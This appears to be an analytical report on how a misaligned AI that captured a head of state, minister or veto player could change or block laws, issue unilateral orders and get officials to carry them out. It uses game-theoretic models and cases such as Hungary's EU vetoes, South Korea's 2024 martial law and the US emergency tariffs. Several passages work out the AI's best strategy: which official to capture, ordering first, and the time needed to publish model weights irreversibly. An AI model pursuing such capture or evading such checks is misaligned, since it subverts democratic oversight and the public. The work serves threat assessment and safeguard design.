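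Suppose that half of all plots are strong and succeed 80 percent of the time if the vizier joins, while the other half are weak and succeed 10 percent of the time. Every plot fails if the vizier stays loyal. To the vizier, loyalty is worth 2, a successful betrayal 10 and a failed one −10, because the ruler takes revenge. A mediocre vizier cannot tell strong plots from weak ones, so he sees an average chance of 45 percent. Joining is worth 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 10 = −1 to him, so he stays loyal. An able vizier can tell them apart and joins only the strong plots, where joining is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The ruler therefore falls in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of plots if the vizier is able, and in none if he is mediocre.

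For a secure ruler who faces a plot once in a hundred years, appointing the able vizier adds only 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk of being overthrown, which the ruler may accept in return for better government. For a weak ruler who faces a plot every second year, it adds 20 points, so weak rulers choose loyalty over ability. Paying the able vizier more than 6 to stay loyal would also work in this example, but only if the vizier believes the ruler will keep the promise. The threat of punishment is limited because a ruler who has lost power cannot punish anyone. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the model's two creators calls it a "toy model", good for a rough idea but often impractical for precise forecasts.

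Egorov and Sonin's model concerns human ministers, so applying it to an AI is inference. The vizier in their model can gain from betraying the ruler without taking the throne, as long as a rival offers enough. A rival general could promise a misaligned AI more computing hardware or fewer human checks on its work, and the AI might be very good at judging which general would win. Gehlbach is developing a newer model with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the adviser can try to replace the ruler through a coup. An AI cannot become president, which would remove the ruler's main reason to fear an able adviser in that model.

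A weak ruler who would never appoint a brilliant minister might accept a brilliant AI, believing that it has no ambitions of its own. Choosing mediocre advisers gives such rulers some protection against clever ones, and they would lose that protection in the regimes where plots are most common. Rulers have misjudged human advisers in the same way. Emperors employed eunuchs partly because a eunuch could not found a dynasty, yet in ninth-century China eunuchs commanded the palace armies and put several emperors on the throne. A more careful ruler might insist on a home-built system with narrow tasks, and so accept worse advice for the sake of safety, as weak rulers do when they choose mediocre ministers.

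### How formal institutions mislead

An assessor who reads only the constitution can overestimate the checks on a ruler, as the vote of Russia's upper house shows. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda warn that formal institutions amount to power-sharing only if they bind the ruler. This applies to democracies too. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that power can gradually concentrate in one leader in any type of regime, without necessarily ending in personalist rule, and that fixed regime labels hide the change. According to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, the United States' score for legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over 100 years, while its scores for elections stayed stable. Frantz, in *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies*, treats the election of a leader who created their own party as an early warning.

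It is also a mistake to overlook checks that appear in no constitution. King Saud of Saudi Arabia had no parliament to answer to, yet senior princes and clerics deposed him in 1964. The most powerful person may also not hold a top office. Deng Xiaoping was the most powerful man in China for years without being head of state, head of government or leader of the party, so guarding only the people in those offices would have left him unprotected.

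Some indices have the same weakness. One widely used measure counts the branches of government that can veto policy changes, adjusting for how much they agree with one another. In Blattman and colleagues' data, this measure is zero for 75 percent of yearly observations of autocracies, so it cannot distinguish most regimes with a strong party committee from those with a lone ruler.

Past behaviour is usually better evidence. An assessor can look for occasions when a council, a party committee or a royal family rejected something the ruler wanted, and check whether the people who objected kept their posts. A body that has never openly refused the ruler isn't necessarily powerless, because a ruler who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. Plans that the ruler withdrew or weakened after private talks would suggest that the body can constrain him or her, though outsiders seldom learn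 of them until years later.

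## How many actors can block the decision

In most governments, a leader won over by an AI still needs other people's agreement to change a law. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) offers a way to count these people by identifying veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before a policy can change. Institutional veto players, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, get this power from the constitution. Partisan veto players are parties that a government cannot do without, such as coalition members.

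Tsebelis counts veto players by starting with the institutions that can block a decision. If the same parties always form a chamber's majority, he counts those parties instead of the chamber. He then removes any player who would accept any change the others accept. Britain usually has one veto player, the governing party. The United States has three: the House, the Senate and the president. Germany has two or three, depending on whether the government's parties also control the upper house.

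### Which policies can pass

A new policy can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the current one. Tsebelis calls the set of such policies the winset of the status quo. Suppose a law sets how much human approval an AI needs when it runs the power grid, from 0 (none) to 10 (a person approves every action). The law is currently at 9, and each player accepts anything closer to its own preferred policy than 9 is.

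| Player | Preferred policy | Accepts |
|---|---|---|
| President | 2 | 0 to 9 |
| Lower house | 5 | 1 to 9 |
| Upper house | 7 | 5 to 9 |

Only policies between 5 and 9 are acceptable to all three. If the upper house preferred 8, it would accept only 7 to 9, and the range would halve with the same number of players, so the distance between players matters as well as their number. If the current law were at 6, the president and the lower house would want to reduce human approval and the upper house would want to increase it, so no change could pass.

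Suppose an AI wants 0 and captures the president, who then also wants 0. The AI gains nothing, because the upper house still refuses anything below 5. If it captures the upper house instead, the range widens to between 1 and 9. The most useful person to capture may therefore be an obscure committee chair who opposes the AI on this one issue, rather than a head of state who already agrees with most of what it wants.

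The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. A player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will choose the policy it likes best among those the others would accept. With nobody captured, the president would propose 5 and the upper house would propose 7. Tsebelis argues that the government usually controls the proposals in a parliamentary system, while Congress usually does in a presidential one. A captured prime minister would therefore probably be more useful to an AI for passing new laws than a captured president, leaving aside what a president can order alone.

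Tsebelis found some evidence for the theory when he compared labour legislation in 16 European countries. Fewer significant laws passed where the veto players were further apart ideologically, even after allowing for how long governments lasted and how much they differed from their predecessors. The study covers only one policy area in one region, but it supports considering how far apart veto players are as well as how many there are.

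### Henisz's index of political constraints

The political scientist Witold Henisz built an index that measures these constraints in each country. According to the QoG Institute's *Political Constraint Index (POLCON) Dataset*, Henisz counts the branches of government with a veto (the executive and the lower and upper chambers of the legislature) and assumes that their preferences and the status quo fall independently at random along a line.

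A simplified version of this calculation shows why each extra veto player reduces the chance of change by less than the one before. With n players, change is possible only if they all lie on the same side of the status quo. The status quo is equally likely to take any of n + 1 places in the order from left to right, and only the two end places allow change. The probability that change is possible is therefore 2/(n + 1), which is 67 percent for two players, 50 percent for three and 40 percent for four.

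Henisz then adjusts the score for two things that a simple count leaves out. The score falls when the same party controls several branches, according to the QoG Institute's *Political Constraints Index III*. It also reflects divisions inside the chambers, because a divided chamber makes policy harder to overturn even when it is on the executive's side, as the ESG Initiative at the Wharton School notes. The index therefore scores the United States lower when one party controls all three of its veto players, whereas a simple count gives three either way.

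The index leaves out the power to make proposals, and it omits courts and regional governments for lack of data, which makes highly constrained countries look more alike than they are (Henisz 2005, *Codebook 2005*). A fuller version adds courts and regional governments, but the QoG Institute's *Political Constraints Index V* notes that the scores describe each country on 1 January, so a change of government in April appears only the following year. A national score can also be wrong for a particular decision. Tsebelis points out that the United States has three veto players on ordinary laws but only one on interest rates, because it has handed monetary policy to an independent agency.

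For assessing risk from AI, the index's most serious weakness is that it assumes the actors' preferences are independent. It corrects for actors who share a party but not for actors who share an adviser, so a country's score would stay the same if its president and both legislative chambers began to rely on the same AI.

### Changing policy and blocking change

A high score means good protection against an AI that wants a new law but poor protection against one that wants to stop a law. The gap widens with more veto players. Suppose every veto player opposes what the AI wants, and it has an independent 30 percent chance of winning over each. With one veto player, it has a 30 percent chance of changing policy and the same chance of blocking a change. With four, its chance of winning over all of them and changing policy is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent, while its chance of winning over at least one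 and blocking a change is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent.

Whether extra veto players make a country safer therefore depends on the rules it already has. They protect strict rules on AI where those exist, but where there are none, they give an AI more opportunities to block new ones.

The four chances are unlikely to be independent. Veto players read the same reports, meet the same lobbyists and talk to one another, so a captured minister may help persuade colleagues. Suppose the AI's arguments are equally likely to be received well in the capital, giving it a 0.5 chance with each player, or badly, giving it a 0.1 chance. The average is still 0.3, but the chance of winning over all four nearly quadruples to 3.1 percent, while the chance of winning over at least one falls to 64 percent.

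If all four veto players had the same AI adviser, and either all trusted it or all distrusted it, its chance of getting a new policy passed would again equal its chance of blocking one, here 30 percent. Something similar could happen with four separate products if one developer trained them all in the same way and they ended up with the same goals. Giving each veto player a different system would mainly protect against unwanted new policies, but it would make blocking easier.

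Winning over one actor can also make another harder to win over. An opposition party, for example, may reject a bill simply because the president supports it. Nobody has measured how strongly officials' reliance on AI is correlated, so an assessor should work out the result both for officials with separate AI advisers and for officials who share the same one, and see whether the conclusion changes.

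### Hungary's vetoes in the European Union

The European Union shows how much a single government can block. Its governments pass about 80 percent of EU laws by qualified majority, but all 27 must agree on foreign policy, defence, the admission of new members and parts of the budget. *The unanimity trap* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026) cites political scientist Michal Ovádek's count of 48 vetoes. Hungary cast 21 of them, and Poland cast the second most, with 7. Most of Hungary's came under Viktor Orbán, who was prime minister from 2010 until 2026.

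In May 2023 Hungary was blocking a €500 million payment to EU countries that had given weapons to Ukraine. Its foreign minister said this was partly because Ukraine had listed a Hungarian bank as a sponsor of the war (OSW, *Another Hungarian veto aimed at Ukraine*, 2023). The blocked sum eventually reached €6.6 billion. Hungary also used its veto to get Russia's UN ambassador, the Russian Olympic Committee and two football teams removed from a sanctions list (Csonka, *Hungary blocks EU military help to Ukraine*, 2024).

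Ovádek (2025) describes the Hungarian government as a "Trojan horse" for foreign authoritarian regimes, particularly Russia. Orbán may simply have been pursuing his own interests, but Hungary's record still gives an idea of what an AI could obstruct if it captured one of the EU's 27 governments.

The other EU governments found several ways around Orbán's veto. When Hungary blocked the EU from sponsoring a UN resolution on monitoring human rights in Russia in 2022, the other 26 member states presented it themselves (Human Rights Watch, *Hungary's Orban is gone now the EU unanimity rule should go too*, 2026). In December 2023, the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine while Orbán was out of the room.

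The EU's freeze on €210 billion of Russian central bank assets needed unanimous renewal every six months until December 2025, when EU governments moved it to Article 122 of the EU treaties, which requires only a qualified majority. Legal scholars objected in *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the freeze was still foreign policy and that the EU had exceeded its powers. SIEPS, a Swedish research institute, warned that countries opposed to the move might retaliate by blocking other decisions.

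That month, EU leaders also agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion through enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets some members go ahead without the rest. The European Council (2025) conclusions exempted Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia from the cost. IEP@BU's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* argued that Hungary and its allies had let both measures through because blocking them had become too damaging for them.

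This was premature. On 23 February 2026 Hungary, which had also threatened to hold up the loan, blocked new sanctions on Russia. The 24 participating states adopted the loan regulation the next day, but the plan also required a change to the EU's long-term budget, which needed unanimous approval. According to Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026), the deadlock ended in April, after Russian oil began flowing again through a damaged pipeline to Hungary and Slovakia. The workaround had removed most of Hungary's power over the loan, but Hungary still delayed the money by about two months.

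Péter Magyar replaced Orbán in spring 2026, and his government soon dropped the block on the €6.6 billion. It also let membership talks with Ukraine begin in June, after a compromise on the rights of Ukraine's Hungarian minority (Jarábik, 2026, *Friends on Ukraine's Terms?*). But it has kept using the veto. In October, after Ukraine changed its minority-language rules, Hungary allowed two more of the six groups of topics in the talks to open, then refused the last two (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*). *Hungary to drop veto on opening full EU talks with Ukraine* (Euronews, 2026) reports that on 20 November diplomats expected it to lift that objection too. The unanimity rule remains, since abolishing it would require unanimity. Whoever leads Hungary's government holds the veto, so protection against capture has to cover every such leader, including one the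 neighbours like.

An AI's chance of blocking an EU decision depends heavily on the voting rule. If, for illustration, it had an independent 2 percent chance of winning over each of the 27 governments, it would have a 42 percent chance of winning over at least one, which is enough to block a decision that requires unanimity. Blocking a qualified majority takes at least four governments that together represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population, and the chance of winning over four or more is about 0.2 percent. However, majority voting also makes it easier for an AI to get a new policy adopted, because it would have fewer governments to win over.

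### How a count goes wrong

Some veto players always agree, so counting them separately exaggerates the obstacles. A French president whose own party controls parliament adds no real constraint. In the power-grid example, the lower house adds none either, because the upper house already refuses everything the lower house would refuse. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed" and drops it from the count. That is reasonable for forecasting laws but risky for judging security, because once the AI has captured the upper house, only the lower house prevents it from abolishing human approval. An assessor should keep absorbed players on the list as backups and check that they don't share an adviser with the players they back up.

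Other vetoes are not written in any constitution. The US Senate formally decides by simple majority, but senators can hold up a bill by prolonging debate, known as a filibuster, and ending one takes 60 of 100 votes. This means 41 senators can stop most important bills, which may explain why the political scientist David Mayhew found about as many significant laws when one party controlled the presidency and Congress as when control was split. Absences can have a similar effect. If a rule requires a majority of all members and a third of them are away, a bill needs three-quarters of those present. An upper house that can only delay a bill may still kill it by delaying it until an election. Tsebelis also leaves out powerful ministers and army officers, whose influence varies too much between countries for a general rule. Courts need separate treatment.

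Recorded vetoes also understate the power to block. Ovádek considers them only a small part of the blocking that occurs, because other governments often change a proposal or offer compensation once they hear a threat. The political scientist Patrick Müller told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that Hungary hid the link between its vetoes and its unrelated demands, such as the release of EU funds. The reasons a government gives for a veto are therefore weak evidence about whose interests it serves.

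A count of veto players can also leave out ways around them. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from a right-wing government, its majority in parliament passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Bypasses can protect against a captured veto player, as they did to some extent in the EU, but a captured leader can use them too.

Referendums are the most important way around veto players when comparing capture with mass persuasion. Tsebelis notes that the other veto players no longer matter if a leader can put a question directly to the voters and the result overrides the legislature. An AI that had captured such a leader could choose the question, but it would still need a majority of voters to approve the proposal. Even leaders with great authority can fail to win that majority. Charles de Gaulle lost a 1969 referendum on reforming the Senate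 and the regions, and resigned the next day.

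## What a leader can order without the legislature

Veto players protect against a captured leader only if the leader needs their agreement. A unilateral order is one an executive can issue without a new law. It takes effect first, and anyone who objects must then find the votes or legal grounds to undo it.

The main way a US president can order something without Congress is by executive order, a written directive. In *Executive Orders*, Richards (2021) notes that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, but American law accepts the power as inherent in the office. Each order still needs a legal basis, either in the president's constitutional role, such as commander-in-chief, or in a statute that gives the president discretion. A president can use an executive order to tell agencies which AI systems to buy or how strictly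 to enforce a safety rule, but not to repeal a statute or spend money that Congress has not approved.

In 1952, in the leading case on these limits, the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. According to the National Constitution Center's *Constitution 101 Resources*, a president's power is greatest when the president acts with Congress and weakest when Congress disapproves. An assessor should therefore list the statutes that already let the executive make decisions, including old and vague ones. An AI adviser that has read every statute would be well placed to find a new use for one, and its interpretation would only have to hold up until the order had achieved its purpose.

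A valid order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president ends it. Presidents can revoke their predecessors' orders with a signature. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A captured president could therefore easily remove a safety rule that rests only on an order.

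### Persuading or acting first

Political scientists disagree about how much a president can achieve by giving orders. Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that a president's power is mainly the power to persuade. Truman predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would say "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen. Neustadt studied three orders that people did obey, including Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, and concluded that each was a painful last resort after persuasion had failed. If Neustadt is right, an AI that captures a president gains a strong bargaining position but still needs the president to win over many other people.

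William Howell argued in *Power without Persuasion* (2003) that presidents often act first and leave others to respond. Congress can pass a bill to overturn an order, but the president can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Howell found that Congress seldom overturned orders and that presidents won most of the court challenges that reached a decision.

In the power-grid example, a captured president can get more by moving first with an order than by seeking a new law. The required level of human approval is 9, the two chambers prefer 5 and 7, and the president wants 0, so a new law could lower the level to 5 at best. Now suppose an old statute lets the president set the level by order, and the member of the lower house whose vote would decide an override prefers 3. If the president orders 3, that member will reject anything higher, so the veto holds and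 the level stays at 3. If the president orders 0, the same member would accept anything below 6, so the two chambers could override the veto and settle on a level between 5 and 6.

An AI that wants a lasting policy would therefore do better with an order of 3. But the override might take months, and an AI that needs the grid to run without human approval for only a week would do better with an order of 0. Howell's model assumes a president who cares where policy ends up and is therefore restrained by the threat of reversal. That threat restrains an AI much less if it wants only to carry out a single irreversible act.

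Veto players can also protect a captured president's order. In the US Congress, 34 of 100 senators or 146 of 435 representatives can sustain a veto if everyone votes, and the president's own party usually has that many. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him by a vote of 248 to 181, short of the 286 votes it needed.

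An Italian government can issue a decree with the force of law, but it lapses after 60 days unless parliament approves it. A US executive order, by contrast, stays in force when Congress is deadlocked.

Neustadt's account fits policies that need new money or years of willing cooperation, while Howell's fits orders that use powers and staff the government already has. Most of what an AI might want from a single order, such as access to a classified network or an exemption from a safety test, needs only those existing powers and staff.

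### South Korea, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law was South Korea's first since 1980. According to Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law*, the constitution lets a president declare martial law to meet a military threat or maintain public order, but the cabinet must review the declaration and the president must notify the National Assembly. The general in command then gains authority over all administrative and judicial matters. If a majority of the Assembly's 300 members (at least 151) request an end to martial law, the president must comply.

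According to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, Yoon declared martial law on television at 10:23 p.m., though other accounts put it up to seven minutes later. He accused the opposition of sympathising with North Korea and offered no direct evidence. At 10:40 the main opposition party called for an emergency session of the Assembly, and the leader of Yoon's own party called for an end to martial law. Martial law took effect at 11 p.m. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) reports that the military announced controls on the media and a halt to political activity at 11:28.

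By around midnight more than 150 lawmakers had reached parliament, but many had trouble getting past police and soldiers to the main chamber. The Assembly's speaker climbed a fence. According to The Korea Times (2024), soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building at 12:24 a.m., while parliamentary staff piled furniture in the corridors to slow them down. At 1:02 a.m., 2 hours and 39 minutes after Yoon's declaration, the lawmakers voted 190–0 to end martial law. The soldiers, who had refrained from using their weapons, began to leave. Yoon announced at 4:27 a.m. that he would accept the vote, and he formally lifted martial law after a cabinet meeting at about 4:30, some six hours after declaring it.

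Cabinet review should have been a safeguard before the decree was issued, but it failed. Dayton Daily News' *Yoon Suk Yeol removed as South Korea's president over short-lived martial law* reports that when the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it found that no formal cabinet meeting had deliberated on the decree and that his deadlock with the opposition was not an emergency that justified martial law. The court also held that judges can review a declaration of martial law, which may deter future presidents. But it ruled four months after the order, and only the Assembly could act in time on the night of the declaration.

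The Assembly succeeded partly because the constitution requires a simple majority and partly because enough members could reach the building. If soldiers had kept 40 of the 190 members outside, the vote would have fallen short. An assessor should therefore check whether a legislature can meet at night, at another site or by video, and who controls access to the building.

Yoon also sent soldiers to the election commission and later said he had wanted to check its computer systems for weaknesses. Nobody has suggested that an AI misled him. But when a president can send out troops based on his own suspicions, false reports to him alone can be enough to start a crisis.

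### The US emergency tariffs

The American tariffs of 2025 took much longer to reverse. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to impose tariffs, and Congress has delegated parts of that power to the president in several statutes. Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. No president had used it for tariffs before. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) describes two sets of tariffs. On 1 February 2025 Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing emergencies that mostly concerned illegal drugs. On 2 April he declared the trade deficit an emergency too and announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every trading partner.

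Importers sued, arguing that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. The Court of International Trade and a federal district court agreed in May 2025, as did an appeals court in August. All three rulings were on hold while the government appealed, so customs officers kept collecting the tariffs for almost nine months after the first ruling.

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the 1977 act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, pointed out that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The act also lists eight other things a president may do to imports, such as block or prohibit them, none of which raises revenue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, argued that tariffs are an ordinary way of regulating imports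 and that an appeals court had read the same phrase that way in 1975, before Congress passed the act.

The ruling did not affect the president's other tariff powers, and Trump turned to them within hours. *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) reports that on the day of the decision he ordered agencies to stop collecting the emergency tariffs. A new 10 percent global tariff took effect on 24 February under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary tariffs of up to 15 percent to deal with balance-of-payments problems. The government had earlier told the appeals court that this section had no obvious application to trade deficits.

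The Court of International Trade ruled against the new tariff in May, but in June an appeals court let collection continue during the case (ABC News, *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now*, 2026). Section 122 tariffs expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them, and these ran out on 24 July. The administration replaced them with tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on imports from 60 economies under Section 301 of the same act, this time on the grounds that those countries had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour (PPAI, *Trump 2.0 Tariff Tracker Summer 2026 Update*, 2026). Small businesses have challenged these too, arguing that the government's findings do not meet the statute's requirements (Law360, *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*).

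The reversal did reduce revenue from import taxes, which fell from a peak of $31.4 billion a month in October 2025 to $22 billion a month in March and April 2026 (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). But the government kept a broad tariff in place through most of 2026 by changing its legal basis twice. A court rules on the legal authority for an order, so a leader who still wants the policy can look for another statute. If an AI had captured the leader, it would speed up this search and could have each new order ready before a court struck down the last one.

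Refunds have taken longer still. The government made the first payments around 11 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). It owed importers $166 billion in total and had repaid more than $115 billion by August, according to Rogelberg's *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds* (2026). Many small businesses among the 330,000 importers are still waiting, and the administration argues that only importers that sued should get refunds. Shoppers who paid higher prices have no direct claim.

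### Counting orders and lawsuits

Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, more than the 220 he signed in his whole first term. States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026) counts another 67 up to about October 2026, bringing his second-term total to roughly 292. The pace has dropped sharply from his first 100 days, when he signed 143.

The number of executive orders is a poor measure of what a president can do alone, because some orders set up advisory committees while others have changed thousands of lives. The count also omits proclamations and memoranda, which can matter just as much. Trump imposed the Section 122 tariff by proclamation, for example.

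Opponents have filed more than 1,000 cases against the Trump administration's policies, according to Just Security's *Litigation Tracker*. That figure includes challenges to actions other than executive orders, and one order can lead to many lawsuits. Trackers also differ in what they include. Lawfare's *Trump Administration Litigation Tracker*, which covers national security, listed 371 active cases in mid-2026.

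Wikipedia's *Legal affairs of the second Trump presidency* gives an Associated Press tally of case outcomes from 3 January 2026. Of 358 cases, courts had fully or partly blocked the policy in 149 and left it in effect in 102, and 107 were pending. Courts had blocked the policy at least in part in 59 percent of the cases with a result. This looks much worse for the president than Howell's record of earlier presidents, but many of the rulings were preliminary, and higher courts may reverse them. Lawyers also choose the cases they expect to win, so the figure doesn't mean that courts would stop 59 percent of a captured president's orders.

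A ruling against an order may not stop it, either. By the date of the tally, three courts had found the emergency tariffs unlawful, and the government was still collecting them. A preliminary injunction suspends a policy while a case continues. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, it can generally protect only the people who sued, so an order can remain in force for everyone else. An assessor learns more from how many days an order applied, and to how many people, than from the share of cases the government lost.

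### How long an order has to last

The emergency tariffs brought in $166 billion over about 385 days, or around $430 million a day. If a court or Congress had ended them as quickly as the Korean Assembly ended martial law, they would have brought in about $108 million. When harm builds up over time like this, faster review reduces it roughly in proportion, and so does an automatic expiry date. A 30-day limit on an order that costs $10 million a day caps the loss at $300 million unless the leader can renew the order.

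Money is also easier to give back than most things a leader can take by order. In February 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt signed the order that led the army to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and intern them. Many lost their homes, their businesses and years of freedom. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in 1944, and in 1988 Congress voted to pay each survivor $20,000.

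| Order | What ended it | Time in force | What reversal could not restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martial law in South Korea, 2024 | Vote of the Assembly | About 6 hours | Little, because the vote came before any mass arrests |
| Seizure of US steel mills, 1952 | Supreme Court | 55 days | Little, because the owners got their mills back |
| US emergency tariffs, 2025–26 | Supreme Court | Just over a year | Lost customers, and higher prices already paid |
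| Exclusion of Japanese Americans, 1942–45 | The government itself | Almost 3 years | Years of freedom, homes and businesses |
| Publishing an AI model's weights (hypothetical) | Nothing | Permanent | Control over the model |

For an irreversible act, the assessor has to compare the time needed to carry it out with the time needed to stop it. Suppose a captured president orders a national laboratory to publish a model's weights, which fill one terabyte. Uploading them at one gigabit per second takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes. The Korean Assembly, which moved about as fast as any legislature could, would have voted 26 minutes after the upload finished.

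Capturing a leader has its clearest advantage over mass persuasion when the leader can act without the legislature. Shifting public opinion takes time, and voters usually have to wait for an election to act on it, whereas a president can sign an order immediately. The advantage depends on what the law lets the leader do alone, so the first step in guarding against it is to list those powers and note how long it would take to reverse the use of each. Where no court or legislature could reverse an action in time, the safeguard has to apply beforehand, such as a second signature from someone who does not rely on the same AI, or a 24-hour wait. A wait could do harm in a real emergency, when the leader may have good reason to act within the hour.

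## Whether officials carry the order out

A president who signs an order still needs other people to carry it out. The implementation gap is the difference between what a leader orders and what the government does.

Officials can delay an order or read it as narrowly as its words allow. Government Executive's *Sometimes, Executive Orders Are No More Powerful Than Tweets* (2019) describes how Trump tweeted his disapproval when the Navy moved to expel Eddie Gallagher from the SEALs, its special forces. A spokesman replied that the Navy follows lawful orders and was awaiting further guidance. That reply gained only a few days. Gallagher stayed a SEAL, and the Navy secretary lost his job. Officials can also refuse outright, resign, or leak a plan so that outsiders have time to stop it.

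An official can object to an order lawfully by asking for it in writing, refusing it as illegal, or reporting it to an inspector or a legislative committee. The leader then knows that the order has stalled and can overrule or replace the official. An official can instead conceal the obstruction and let the leader believe that the order is going ahead. Concealment might stop a captured leader for longer, because the leader won't look for someone more obedient. But nobody can hold the official to account for it, and it works just as well against an elected leader with a sensible policy.

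### The withdrawal from Syria

In December 2018 Trump announced that all US troops, then about 2,000, would leave Syria, where they were fighting the Islamic State group alongside Kurdish-led forces. The defence secretary, Jim Mattis, resigned, and so did Brett McGurk, the envoy to the international coalition against the group. James Jeffrey, the envoy for Syria, stayed and took over McGurk's job. Trump then agreed to keep a few hundred troops in Syria. In October 2019 he ordered another withdrawal, but again agreed to keep some troops there, this time to guard oil fields.

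Jeffrey described this as he retired, in Defense One's *Outgoing Syria Envoy Admits Hiding US Troop Numbers; Praises Trump's Mideast Record* (2020). Each time Trump wanted to leave, Jeffrey said, officials came up with "five better arguments" for staying, and Trump accepted them. That is ordinary advice, but Jeffrey also said that his team was "always playing shell games" to keep the leadership from knowing how many troops were in Syria. Trump had officially agreed to 200 to 400, depending on the report. Anonymous officials put the real number at about 900 in late 2020.

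Jeffrey thought the policy had succeeded, which may have led him to exaggerate his part in it. The exact number of troops was classified, and he did not say who gave the White House which figure. Still, the case suggests that a leader's orders are weakest when, like the withdrawal, they need months of work by many people in a distant place, and the leader depends on those same people to tell him whether the work is being done. An AI adviser with access to flight and supply records could have counted the troops for the president. AI could therefore narrow the gap between a leader's orders and what officials do just by checking on the officials, long before it could replace any of them.

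### Korean officers on the night of martial law

South Korea's National Assembly was able to vote down martial law in December 2024 partly because officers did less than their superiors asked.

Kwak Jong-keun, the general commanding the special forces, told parliament and later the Constitutional Court that President Yoon phoned him at about 12:30 a.m. By his account, Yoon said there did not yet seem to be a quorum and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Kwak understood this to mean lawmakers, discussed it with a commander at the scene, and did not have the troops force their way into the chamber. Yoon denied giving such an order. His former defence minister testified that the instruction was about "agents", meaning soldiers. The Korean words for "agents" and "lawmakers" sound similar.

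Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the command that defends the capital, testified that his general ordered him to go into the Assembly and bring lawmakers out. Cho asked the general to reconsider and told reinforcements not to cross a bridge that leads there. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon told him to round people up and that the head of military counterintelligence then read him a list of names. Hong stopped writing the names down and did not help. Three days later he told lawmakers about it.

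A delay earlier in the evening may have mattered as much as these refusals. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who handled requests to enter the restricted airspace over Seoul, told parliament that he had held up the special forces' helicopters because nobody would say what the flight was for. The helicopters waited about 40 minutes. Soldiers got into the Assembly's main building about half an hour after midnight. Without the delay, they might have been inside shortly before midnight, when many lawmakers were still trying to reach the chamber.

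Many others obeyed. Police blocked the gates, and soldiers photographed servers at the election commission. The witnesses also had reason to present themselves as reluctant, since several faced prosecution. But the Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively.

Soldiers who face an angry crowd have a practical reason to hesitate, and a popular order would not draw one. An AI that had captured a leader might therefore still want to win public support through mass persuasion, to make officials more willing to obey.

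### How often agencies act on executive orders

Dramatic cases are weak evidence of whether officials carry out ordinary orders. Kennedy (2014) studied US executive orders from 1989 to 2011 and counted an agency as responding if it published a final regulation that cited the order as part of its authority.

| Type of order | Estimated chance that an agency responds |
|---|---|
| Any order, on average | Just under 2.5 percent |
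| Names the agency | About 8.5 percent |
| Asks for a formal regulation | About 35 percent |
| Does both | Over 67 percent |

The lowest figure, 3 percent, understates how often officials carry out orders. Many orders, such as those that set up an advisory committee, need no regulation, and the measure misses any order that an agency carries out in another way. The last row is the most useful because it covers orders that clearly call for a regulation, and about a third of those still got no response. An AI that drafts a president's orders could easily make them specific, but that might not raise the response rate to 67 percent, because presidents may be specific mainly when they already expect cooperation.

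Kennedy found that agencies responded less when their head disagreed with the president or when political appointees made up more of their staff. The study found no significant effect of an agency's general ideology. Kennedy suggests that agencies with more appointees may be less competent, though the study did not test this. A captured president who fills an agency with loyalists might therefore get less done.

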